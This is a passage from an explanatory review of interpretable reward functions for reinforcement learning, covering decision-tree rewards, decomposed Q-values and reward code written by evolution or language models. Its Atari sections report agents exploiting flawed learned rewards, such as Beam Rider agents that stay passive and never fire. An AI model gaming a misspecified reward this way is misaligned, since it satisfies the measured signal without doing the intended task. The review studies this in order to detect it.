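Class leaves did worse even though the designer gives them more information. In the tree for digits 0 to 3, two of the leaves always returned 0 and the other two always returned 3, so the hard reward could not give a 1 or a 2 its correct value. With interpolated leaves, the soft reward came close to the neural one, and the hard reward scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower than the soft one on the two larger sets of digits.

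Switching from the soft reward to the hard one reduced the reward's accuracy more than the agent's return. On digits 0 to 9, the soft reward agreed with 90.8% of held-out comparisons and the hard reward with 81.8%, against 92.4% for the neural reward. An agent can evidently do well with a reward that disagrees with almost one comparison in five. Many of these errors may involve paths with similar totals, where a mistake matters little to an agent looking for high digits.

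### Is a heatmap a reading of a test?

Each test on a digit has 784 weights. To visualise a test, Kalra and Brown start with a blank image, switch each pixel on and off in turn, and plot the change in the routing probability. In the tree for digits 0 to 3, the top test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, mainly by pixels in the lower centre. One of the two lower tests detected the vertical stroke of a 1. The other distinguished a 3 from a 0 by the point in the middle of the 3 and the left-hand curve of the 0.

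For these tests, the heatmap accurately shows the weights. Switching on pixel j changes the sum from b to b + wⱼ, so a larger weight always produces a larger change. But a reader can't tell where a particular image will go without adding up hundreds of products, which is far beyond Lipton's strictest sense of interpretability. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be on together, so different weights can give nearly the same predictions, as with the overlapping features in a weighted sum.

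The heatmap therefore only suggests that this test detects a vertical stroke. Erasing the stroke from real digits and checking whether the routing changes would give stronger evidence than the heatmap's resemblance to a digit.

Heatmaps are less reliable for the convolutional tests that Kalra and Brown use on more complex images, and give at best a hint of what those tests detect. Such a test slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, shrinks any negative results towards zero, then takes a weighted sum. Suppose a filter adds two neighbouring pixels and subtracts 1, and the next step divides negative results by 100. A blank image gives −0.01, either pixel alone gives 0, and both together give 1. The heatmap would show a change of only 0.01 for each pixel, not the change of 1.01 that the two produce together.

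Deeper trees are harder to read, even when each test is simple. The tree for digits 0 to 9 has 15 tests. Its top test seems to separate upright shapes from rounded ones, but 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s can take either branch depending on the handwriting, so a reader can't trace a single path for "3".

### Breakout and Beam Rider

The hardest experiments used two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and in Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships. Each input was a stack of four video frames, or 28,224 numbers. The trees had three convolutional tests and four interpolated leaves with values between 0 and 1. Kalra and Brown compared the trees with T-REX, an earlier neural reward, using the preference data published with it.

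Some leaves were unreachable. In Breakout, only two of the four received any states. Kalra and Brown therefore trained a second version of each tree with a penalty, borrowed from Frosst and Hinton, for tests that send most inputs the same way. Before scaling, the penalty is 0.69 for a test that splits its inputs evenly and 2.31 for one that sends 99% to one side. The table shows interquartile mean game scores from ten training runs per reward.

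| Game | Soft | Hard | Soft, with penalty | Hard, with penalty | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

The best tree reached 60% of the T-REX score in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider. In Breakout, the soft reward with the penalty had a higher ordinary average than T-REX (83.5 against 58.3), but its standard deviation was 131, so a few very good runs account for much of that average.

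Kalra and Brown sorted game states by their probability of going left and looked at the first and last to see what the tests responded to. They call the sorted sequence a synthetic trace. In Breakout, the states at one end had many bricks missing and those at the other had few. The tree rewarded missing bricks, whereas the game awards points when the ball hits a brick. Kalra and Brown class this as causal confusion and as another silent misalignment, because the agent still appears to play as intended. A reward for missing bricks could discourage the agent from hitting the last brick, since a new wall appears once the first is cleared.

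In Beam Rider, one test gave a reward of 1 to states where a shot seemed about to hit an enemy and 0 to states where it had just hit. A successful hit makes the screen flash yellow. Kalra and Brown found that losing a life does too, so the tree had apparently treated both flashes as bad. Agents trained on the trees moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Agents trained on T-REX did the same, but nothing in that network had revealed the problem in advance.

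This is the best evidence that a tree on images can reveal a bad reward early, since the flaw was visible in the traces and the agents then behaved badly in a way that fits it. The evidence is not conclusive, because two extreme frames can differ in many ways and singling out the flash was a human interpretation. Editing the flash out of some frames and checking their rewards would have tested that interpretation directly. The comparison also lacks agents trained on the game's real score, so some of the passivity may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward.

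One possible way to repair this flaw is to ask people why they preferred a clip. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons to steer the reward away from irrelevant features, and report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions change. The answer "because it shot down a ship" would have given the Beam Rider tree information that the preference alone left out.

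### Soft rewards for training, hard rewards for reading

Kalra and Brown conclude that the hard reward is easier to read, because it comes from a single leaf, but that the soft reward trains better agents on difficult tasks. They suspect that the hard reward gives too little feedback. A tree with four leaves can return at most four different rewards, so an agent may improve for a long time without any change in its score. The soft reward can rise a little with each improvement.

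The Atari results support this only weakly. The best tree for each game used the soft reward. The soft reward did better in three of the four matched comparisons by interquartile mean, but in only two by ordinary mean, and scores varied greatly between runs.

Lack of feedback is one possible explanation, but some of the loss comes from replacing the fitted function with a different one. The program fits only the soft reward to the comparisons. On the digits, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by 9 points when the output changed from soft to hard, before any agent had trained on either.

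Research on tree policies shows how large that loss can be. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a trained soft tree readable by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each test. When Marton and colleagues applied this kind of conversion on CartPole, the score fell from 500 to 128. Their own method uses yes/no tests on single features throughout training and treats them as smooth only when calculating how to adjust them. It needs no conversion and scored 500. Kalra and Brown's hard reward keeps every weight, so it should lose less than a full conversion. Training the hard reward directly might still recover some of the lost accuracy. Because this would not add feedback between leaves, it would also help separate the two explanations.

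### Making the tests simpler

Later work on making these trees more readable has mostly focused on classifiers and policies, and there appears to be no newer tree reward trained on images. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) penalises tests that spread their weight over many inputs. If ρⱼ is input j's share of a test's total absolute weight, the effective number of inputs is 1 / Σρⱼ². For example, shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.7 effective inputs.

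On digit images of 8 × 8 pixels, the penalty reduced this number from 45 to 9 on average, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. On a table of wine measurements, the number fell from 8.9 to 1.5, but accuracy dropped from 100% to 93.9%. Yang did not study whether people understood the trees better. The digit tree had 63 tests, and the largest weight in each made up about 70% of the total on average, so many tests depended mostly on a single pixel. A single-pixel test is easy to state but may not mean much, especially on larger images, where each pixel covers only a tiny part of the digit.

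Growing the tree unevenly can reduce the number of tests. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) adds tests where they are most useful instead of filling every level. With enough tests, these trees came closer than full trees of the same size to the performance of the controller they imitated.

*VisionReward* (2024) scores generated images and videos without pixel tests. A vision-language model answers a list of yes/no questions about each image, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers, with weights fitted to human preferences. In Beam Rider, one question might be whether an enemy ship has just exploded, and another whether the player has lost a life. A reader could then easily spot a mistake such as a negative weight on the first question. However, the answers come from a large neural network, so, as with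 a named neural feature, they may not match what the question describes. If the model confused the yellow flashes that mark these two events, the reward would be wrong even with sensible weights.

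## Splitting a reward into labelled components

VisionReward's score is a sum of named terms, one for each question. Many hand-written rewards for control have the same form. In LunarLander, for example, the reward combines a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and several terms that guide the spacecraft towards the pad. Most training programs pass only the total to the agent. If the program keeps the terms separate, the agent can learn a Q-value for each. A reader can then see which terms made the agent prefer one action to another, which the reward alone doesn't show.

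### The value of a sum is a sum of values

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of components:

R(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s, a)

A linear reward is the simplest case, with one feature per component, but a component can be any function of the state and action. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return that component i alone is expected to bring if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that the full Q-value splits in the same way:

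Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The first line defines a Q-value, where E means the average over everything that might happen next. The second line substitutes the components for the reward. The third reorders the sums and uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. All these averages must be over the same future behaviour, so every component needs the same policy.

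### Every component needs the same policy

Many agents learn Q-values by a rule that looks one step ahead. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the program moves its estimate for component i towards

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. In ordinary Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest value in s′. With several components, the program could use the action that is best for component i or the one that is best for the sum.

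*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) found that the agent as a whole behaves suboptimally if each component computes its values from its own best next action. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can go to goal A, go to goal B, or wait. Each goal is worth 1, and reaching either one ends the run. With γ = 0.9, waiting has a value of 0.9 for component A, because the agent could still go to A on the next step, and 0.9 for component B for the same reason. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while going to either goal scores 1, so the agent keeps waiting and never earns anything.

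The score of 1.8 would require the agent to reach both goals, which no policy can do. If we instead calculate both components using the action that is best for their sum, such as going to A, waiting is worth 0.9 for A and 0 for B, so the agent goes to a goal at once.

Maximising each component separately can overestimate the total but never underestimate it, because

maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

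The two sides differ whenever no single action is best for every component. Laroche and colleagues give a maze example in which an agent stands between three fruits and a wall. Stepping towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two, so if γ is above 0.5, the agent pushes against the wall forever.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knew that separate maximisation is generally not optimal. They accepted this because each component depends on only a few measurements, which makes its values much easier to learn. Their best-known agent plays Ms. Pac-Man and has a component for every pellet, fruit and ghost. It scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

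That agent doesn't maximise each component, however. Its values assume that Ms. Pac-Man will move at random after the current step. All the components share this assumption, so their values add up correctly, but they describe a random player and make the ghosts look more dangerous than they are to a skilled one. When few pellets were left, the predicted danger from ghosts outweighed the remaining points, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the points and reducing the weight on ghosts. The resulting values work well for choosing actions, but they would poorly explain what the agent expects to happen.

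In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues wanted values accurate enough to serve as explanations, and compared three rules for choosing the next action, a′. The table also includes the random policy from Ms. Pac-Man.

| Assumed next action | Policy that the component values describe |
|---|---|
| Best for that component | A different policy for each component |
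| Whatever the agent actually does next (Sarsa) | The policy during training, including random exploration |
| Every action equally likely | A random policy |
| Best for the sum (drQ) | The policy that maximises the whole reward |

Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa leads to the best overall policy. But Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that Sarsa's component values include the effects of exploration, which designers usually switch off after training. Exploring less during training wouldn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects. They proved that drQ converges to the best policy and the correct component values when the program stores a separate value for every state and action, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

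They tested the rules in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values. Sarsa and drQ both learned the best policy, and their component values were almost exactly right. With separate maximisation, the agent got stuck directly below a treasure chest, repeatedly walking into a wall. Its gold value was calculated as if it would go back for some gold bars, and its treasure value as if it would open the chest. Opening the chest ended the run, so walking into the wall seemed to keep both rewards available.

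### Explaining a choice between two actions

Suppose a lander is descending fast and can either fire its main engine or do nothing. Its reward has three components, and a crash subtracts 100 from it. The agent estimates a 10% chance of crashing if it fires and a 40% chance if it does nothing. Ignoring discounting, the values might be as follows.

| Component | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
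|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −10 | −40 | +30 |
| Speed penalty | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| Fuel | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| Total | −27 | −59 | +32 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column, without its total, a reward difference explanation. Firing is better for avoiding a crash and reducing speed, but worse for fuel. The differences matter more than the values themselves. For example, the fuel penalty after firing is 9, but 4 of that would be incurred anyway.

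With a dozen components, this list becomes tedious to read. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it. The program first adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which here come to 5. It then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs that total, taking the largest first. The crash component's advantage of 30 is enough by itself, so the explanation leaves out speed.

The second step finds the disadvantages that make all the chosen advantages necessary. The program adds up the chosen advantages, leaving out the smallest. Only one was chosen here, so the sum is 0. The program then finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds this sum. Here, that set contains only fuel. In words, the agent fires because the lower risk of a crash outweighs the extra fuel.

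If the fuel penalty were much larger, with a difference of −32, firing would still be better by 5 points. But the crash component, at 30, would no longer outweigh fuel on its own, so the first set would contain both crash and speed, which sum to 37. The second set would contain fuel, because its disadvantage of 32 exceeds the 30 that remains without speed. The explanation would then list all three components and be no shorter than the full one.

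These explanations depend on how the designer divides the reward. If the designer had combined speed and fuel into one component called "flying costs", its difference would be +7 − 5 = +2. Firing would then appear better in every respect, and the explanation would no longer show the trade-off with fuel, even though the agent would behave the same way.

### Splitting the critic

The rules above suit agents that choose from a short list of actions. Robots often choose continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint, and many use actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q-values. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Because the critic estimates values for the current policy, its components all describe the same behaviour.

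MacGlashan and colleagues convert such an agent in three steps:

1. Give the critic one output per component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output on the reward from its own component, using the algorithm's usual rule.
3. Add up the outputs, with their weights, and use the total to improve the actor.

They applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. They treated this bonus as one more component. The simplest version, SAC-D-Naive, often did worse than SAC, so they made two corrections.

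One correction concerns overestimates. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The naive version took the lower estimate for each component separately, which can give a total lower than either critic's. Suppose one critic predicts −10 for crashing and −2 for fuel, a total of −12, while the other predicts −6 and −5, a total of −11. The lower estimates for the separate components are −10 and −5, which add up to −15. The corrected version uses both estimates from the critic with the lower total, −12.

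The other correction concerns the network that the components share. A change to this network that improves the prediction for one component can worsen the prediction for another, and a component with very large errors can dominate training. The CAGrad method reweights the changes to help the component that would otherwise improve least.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these versions on LunarLander and seven tasks with simulated legged robots, with ten training runs each. All versions used settings published for SAC. The speeds in the table come from a two-legged robot on an obstacle course.

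| Version | Corrections | Performance compared with SAC | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Not needed | Same | 174 |
| SAC-D-Naive | None | Significantly worse overall | Not reported |
| SAC-D | Critics | Similar or slightly worse on most tasks, much worse on Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D-CAGrad | Critics and CAGrad | Slightly better overall, with more variation | 26 |

Splitting the value doesn't have to make the agent worse, but the version that reliably matched SAC's performance trained about a seventh as fast. A faster solver for CAGrad might reduce the slowdown.

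The failure on Ant came from rare runs that ended early. Even an untrained Ant seldom fails badly enough to end a run, so the critic saw few examples. When a run did end early, the critic's predictions of future progress, effort and survival were all suddenly wrong, and the large errors destabilised training. In an undivided critic, some of these errors probably cancel, because lost progress lowers the total reward while saved effort raises it. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed early endings from the task, SAC and SAC-D performed much more similarly.

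### Which components influence a decision

A component can have a large value without affecting what the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three components and an action made up of two numbers. The third component adds a large amount to the Q-value, but nearly the same amount for every action, so removing it would hardly change the agent's choice. Removing the second component would send the agent towards the action that the first favours.

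If a walking robot earns 1 point for each time step it stays upright and the discount factor γ is 0.99, this component of the reward is worth about 100 while the robot is stable. Small changes in the force at a knee won't make the robot fall, so the component is worth about 100 for all of them.

Ideally, a component's influence would be the distance between the best action with it and the best action without it. This would require training a new agent for every component. MacGlashan and colleagues instead compare a single step of improvement:

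influence of i = λ × ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is the size of the step. Dividing each component's influence by the sum of all the influences gives a fraction that readers can follow over time. In one run of a robot on the obstacle course, forward progress almost always had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit or got stuck in front of an obstacle.

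Because the total is a sum, ∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ is the slope of component i. The measure is therefore good at finding components that don't matter, but it can't always rank those that do. Suppose a lander chooses a thrust a between 0 and 1. One component is worth −9(a − 0.5)² and another −(a − 1)². The best thrust is 0.55, where the slopes are −0.9 and +0.9, so both components have the same influence by this measure. Removing the first would move the best thrust to 1, while removing the second would move it only to 0.5, so the first has nine times as much influence by the ideal measure.

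In LunarLander, both research groups found that the terms for guiding the craft affected decisions much more than the landing bonus or the crash penalty did. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this even close to the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. They warn that the guiding terms are only meant to help training, while the real aim is a safe landing.

Large differences between actions in the combined value of the guiding terms could be a serious warning. If the terms were true potential shaping, they would cancel along every path, and their combined value would be minus the potential of the current state, whatever the agent did next. The difference between any two actions would then be zero. Large differences mean that either the learned values are wrong or the terms don't fully cancel. If they don't cancel, they can change which policy is best.

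### Finding a fault in the landing prediction

In another test, MacGlashan and colleagues compared the value that a trained LunarLander agent predicted for each component with the return it then received. Most predictions were accurate, but near the end of a run, the prediction for the landing bonus stayed flat while the actual return kept rising as the bonus approached.

The cause was the simulator's delay of many steps between touchdown and the bonus. All the measurements stay constant during this delay, so the critic received the same input whether the bonus was one step away or thirty. The researchers added a measurement of how long the craft had been still. They then trained new value models for the landing bonus, with and without this measurement, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. Adding the measurement reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised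 the correlation with the actual return from 0.52 to 0.996.

The agent could already land, so this experiment improved the prediction rather than the behaviour, but it still shows why labels are useful. An error in a single total could have come from any component, whereas the labels made it possible to trace this one to landing, and then to the steps after touchdown. The fault was in the agent's measurements, so reading the reward would not have revealed it.

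Labels also make some errors obvious. A penalty can never have a positive value, but Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for penalties in the agent that maximised each component separately. They found that the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network, had produced small positive values early in training, which the learning rule then amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version of this error in their crash component and prevented it by capping the training targets at zero and penalising positive predictions.

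In a third case, the labels led to a change in training. On the obstacle course, an untrained robot falls long before it learns to walk, so the penalty for falling dominated its early decisions and it often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on this penalty at 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training, and the robot made more progress early on.

### Robots that grasp and land

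A robot's individual movements are hard to explain even with labelled values. If several objects lie to the left of a gripper, a high value for moving left doesn't show which one the robot is reaching for. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by making each action a whole manoeuvre, such as picking up whatever is at a chosen point in an image. For each reward component, a neural network gives every point a Q-value. The program adds up the components' Q-values at each point and picks the point with the highest total. It also trains all the networks on the action with the highest total.

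In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up cubes rather than bowls, in order of colour, and a flying robot had to find a flat, coloured surface to land on. In the grasping task, the agent trained on the split reward chose correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for an agent trained on the undivided reward. Both kinds of agent chose correctly 90% of the time in the landing task, but that test had only ten runs with one choice each.

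In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube scored 0.54 higher on colour and 0.23 lower on shape. A language model, given these numbers, explained that the better colour outweighed the worse shape. This matches the numbers but hides a problem that deserved investigation. Both objects were cubes, so picking up either earns the same reward for shape. The 0.23 gap must come from something else, such as an error in the network, a lower chance of a firm grip, or a difference in which objects are left for later.

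More recent robotics work uses components mainly to speed up learning:

- In *SLAC* (2025), a real robot learns one Q-value for each reward term. A table of zeros and ones records which parts of the action can affect which term, so that a term's value can't pick up accidental correlations with the other parts. A designer can often write this table, and a program can also learn it from data.
- The method in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each component its own branch of the value network, and uses a language model to create and select rules for weighting the components as training proceeds.
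- In *Graph-Operator World Models for Morphology-Parameter Generalization in Continuous Control* (2026), the predicted reward is a sum of terms for the whole robot, for each part of its body, and for each actuator. They cover progress and posture, contact, and effort respectively.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component's value by time step. For example, two actions might both have a crash value of −10, but one might risk a crash now and the other a crash in fifty steps that the agent could still avoid with a better policy. *TalkToAgent* (2025) also splits values by component and time, and uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each component separately. Comparing the totals from both versions of the code on recorded states would reveal a missing term, but not a misleading label.

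### What the labels leave open

All of these explanations depend on labels chosen in advance. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list this as a limitation, because the designer has to know the structure of the reward before training. They add that component values don't show which parts of the state matter. For instance, a large crash value doesn't show whether the agent is reacting to its speed or its angle. Their method learns a separate filter for each component that keeps only the information needed to predict that component.

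Readers also learn little from a component's label when the component is itself a neural network. In the 2026 robot model, the reward terms are learned functions. The formula fixes each term's inputs, but not what the term computes from them. If training compares only the total with the true reward, the term for progress and posture could include part of the penalty for effort.

An algorithm can find components automatically, but many splits are useless, such as dividing a reward into two equal halves. The method in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) therefore favours components that an agent can obtain separately, and requires each one to provide some reward. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a training term that favours components with different returns. Either method may find a meaningful split, but a person still has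 to name each component by looking at when it gives reward, and the name may be wrong in situations that the person didn't look at.

The component values describe only the current policy. If the lander's designer makes the fuel penalty ten times as large, multiplying the fuel values by ten gives the correct new total for the old policy. That total doesn't predict the behaviour of a retrained agent, which might fall further before braking. The same limit applies to *Strategy Masking* (2025), a method that lets designers change the weights on component values without retraining the agent. Setting the lander's fuel weight to zero would make the agent choose its next action by crash risk and speed alone, but its estimates of both would still assume that it goes back to saving fuel on the following step.

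## Writing the reward as a formula or as code

The LunarLander components came from a reward that programmers wrote by hand. A program can instead search for a formula or piece of code to use as the reward. Whoever sets up the search has to decide which operations a candidate may use, how to score it, and how to stop it from growing too long. The choice of operations limits what the search can find. For example, a search that used only addition and multiplication could never reproduce CartPole's sharp limits.

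### Evolved formulas

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) evolves reward formulas by trial and error. Its method, LISR, builds each formula from 17 operations, including basic arithmetic, sines and cosines, maximum and minimum, and an if-then gate. It creates new formulas by randomly replacing part of an old one or by swapping parts between two. A limit of three layers of operations keeps the formulas short.

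To score a formula, the program trains an agent using the formula as its reward and adds up the environment's true reward over an episode. The search therefore needs only the total true reward for each episode, because the formula supplies the reward at each step.

In each experiment, half of the 50 learners trained on reward formulas. The other half were policies evolved directly, without a formula, and all 50 shared their recorded experience. This mixture beat evolution alone on three of four simulated robots. Learners with formulas but no evolved policies did badly on the robots, although they reached the top score in two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher.

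The PixelCopter agent steers a helicopter between a floor, a ceiling and oncoming blocks. Sheikh and colleagues print a reward for it that uses 22 operations on eight inputs. They say this reward is easier to analyse than the rival neural method, which has 5,634 parameters, but they decline to call it interpretable.

It is in fact possible to work out exactly what this formula does. Its last step returns the smaller of two numbers, the action's number divided by 10 and a test result z. The result z is 1 if two intermediate values are equal and 0 otherwise. One of those values is minus an absolute value, so it is never above 0. The other is either the square of the action's number or something no smaller than 0.1, so it is never below 0. They can be equal only if both are 0, which requires action number 0, and then the formula returns 0 anyway. For every input, the whole formula therefore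 equals

reward = the smaller of (action number / 10) and 0

The distances, positions and cosines have no effect. If the game numbers its actions from 0, as is usual, every step earns a reward of 0.

An agent can't learn to fly from that. Perhaps the printed formula differs from the one that trained the successful agents. Or the successful agents may have come from selection, because LISR always keeps the policies with the best game scores, and in a simple game this may be enough. When a search scores a formula only by the agent it produces, a formula that does nothing can score well. A few lines of algebra are enough to show the problem here, but they would not be for a network with thousands of parameters.

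### Language models as authors

Random changes to a formula are mostly useless, so later methods have a language model write the code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a description of the task and the simulator's source code. The model writes 16 candidate rewards per round for five rounds, and the whole search runs five times, for a total of 400 candidates per task. *Eureka* trains an agent on each candidate that runs without errors and picks the reward whose agent does best by a true measure of success. The model then rewrites that reward after seeing how each of its terms changed during training. In one example, where a robot hand has to turn an object, the model sharpened the term for the object's angle, changed the formula for fingertip distance and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

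Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, its search for rewards requires a program that measures success, and no one has such a program for tasks like scrambling an egg. *Eureka* also describes a version that takes written comments from people.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) doesn't use a true score. Its model writes the reward code from a goal in plain language and a short Python description of the robot and objects. After training, a person can watch videos of the agent and describe what is wrong, and the model revises the code. Without this feedback, the rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On a difficult cube-stacking task, feedback raised one draft's success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The people giving feedback saw the videos and learning curves but not the code, so the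 experiment doesn't test whether anyone could have found the faults by reading it.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *EvoNav* (2026), for example, evolves reward code for robots that navigate among people, and shows the model several measures of performance after each round of training. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that all these methods still produce a trained policy, and that the code is used only to train it.

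### From demonstrations to code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start from demonstrations alone, with neither a true score nor a description of the task. ELEMENTAL also learns from demonstrations, but its language model writes only the features. In GRACE, the model writes the entire reward, in four steps:

1. The model looks at expert trajectories and random ones, and drafts several reward programs in Python.
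2. Each program scores all the recorded states. It does well if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others.
3. The model rewrites the better programs. It sees the code, some of the states that the code got wrong, and the reward that each of them received. The 20 best programs survive to the next round.
4. An agent trains on the best program for a limited time. Its trajectories join the non-expert examples, and the search resumes.

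The score in the second step comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the neural method from the section on weighted sums. For a state with reward r, let

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π)

where π is the probability that the current policy takes the recorded action. The program's score is the average of log D over expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the others. The best possible score is 0.

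Suppose π is always 0.5. A program that gives expert states a reward of 2 and other states a reward of −2 scores −0.07 − 0.24 = −0.31. A program that gives every state a reward of 2 scores −0.07 − 2.76 = −2.83. The search picks programs for rewriting with probability proportional to the exponential of their score, so it would pick the first program about 12 times as often as the second.

Scoring a program this way only requires running it on stored states, whereas Eureka trains an agent for every candidate. The fourth step takes a lot of compute, but the search repeats it at most ten times. This step finds states that the current program scores incorrectly, a check that held-out data can't provide. However, every state the agent visits counts as a bad example, so the search may start to penalise good behaviour once the agent does the task well.

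### Results on robots, puzzles and phones

Sapora and colleagues first tested the method on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. The table compares average returns under the true reward. AIRL stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a closely related neural method.

| Robot | Trained on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
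|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The learned code reached between 77% and 98% of the return from the true reward. It usually matched or beat the neural rewards, but on Walker its returns varied by about 600 between runs, so that comparison is inconclusive. On Humanoid, both neural methods did better than the code with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about the long lists of numbers that describe this robot. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model, which is what 100 rounds of 20 rewrites would need.

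BabyAI is a collection of small grid puzzles with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The programs learned from eight expert trajectories per puzzle ranked every held-out expert state above every other state. Agents trained on these programs matched or beat agents trained on the true reward in 16 of 20 puzzles. In one puzzle, success rose from 74% to 99%. The true reward is given only on success, so code that also rewards progress can be easier to learn from.

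GAIL never did better than GRACE on these puzzles, even with 2,000 trajectories for each. However, the comparison favours GRACE, because GAIL's reward network had to process images, while GRACE's code read a grid of numbers giving each object's type and colour.

Sapora and colleagues invented three of the puzzles so that the language model could not have seen them. Two were nearly impossible even with the true reward. In the third, the agent must open the door that matches a key's colour, and it succeeded 79% of the time with the true reward but 35% with the learned one, GRACE's largest shortfall. One puzzle is weak evidence, but it suggests that the language model's familiarity with published puzzles may have helped GRACE on those. It also shows that a program can separate the recorded states perfectly and still train an agent badly.

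In a puzzle about opening two doors in order, the model often proposed rewards that ignored the order. In another, about moving two balls to opposite rooms, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. A single counterexample can correct either mistake. Training an agent would tend to produce such counterexamples, but Sapora and colleagues skipped that step for BabyAI because they considered it unnecessary.

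They also left it out for AndroidWorld, a simulated phone on which the agent sets a timer and starts or pauses a stopwatch. The model saw about a dozen demonstrations for the timer and eight for each stopwatch task, and its code again separated the held-out states perfectly. This was a fairly easy test, because the roughly 800 bad examples came from other apps, and the code could have rejected most of them just by recognising the Clock app. The agents' progress appears as a single curve averaged over the three tasks, so a failure on one task would be hard to see.

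### Reading a learned program

Sapora and colleagues print one of the rewards for Hopper, a one-legged robot. This reward is about 35 lines long and refers to measurements by number. Adding up the terms that affect each measurement gives a much shorter version.

| Measurements | Points per unit above 0 | Points per unit below 0 | What the comments claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −2 | −2.5 | Bonus below 0, penalty above |
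| 5 | +3 | −1 | Bonus above 0, penalty below |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 | −1 | 0 | Penalty for large positive values |

The comments on the first row are wrong. The code doubles any negative value and adds the result to the reward, which lowers it. A later line subtracts another half point per unit, supposedly to keep the bonus from growing too large, although there is no bonus. As a result, a value of −0.4 lowers the reward by 1 point and a value of +0.4 lowers it by only 0.8, so the program penalises the side that its comments associate with poor behaviour slightly less. Comments don't affect a program's score, so nothing in the search corrects them.

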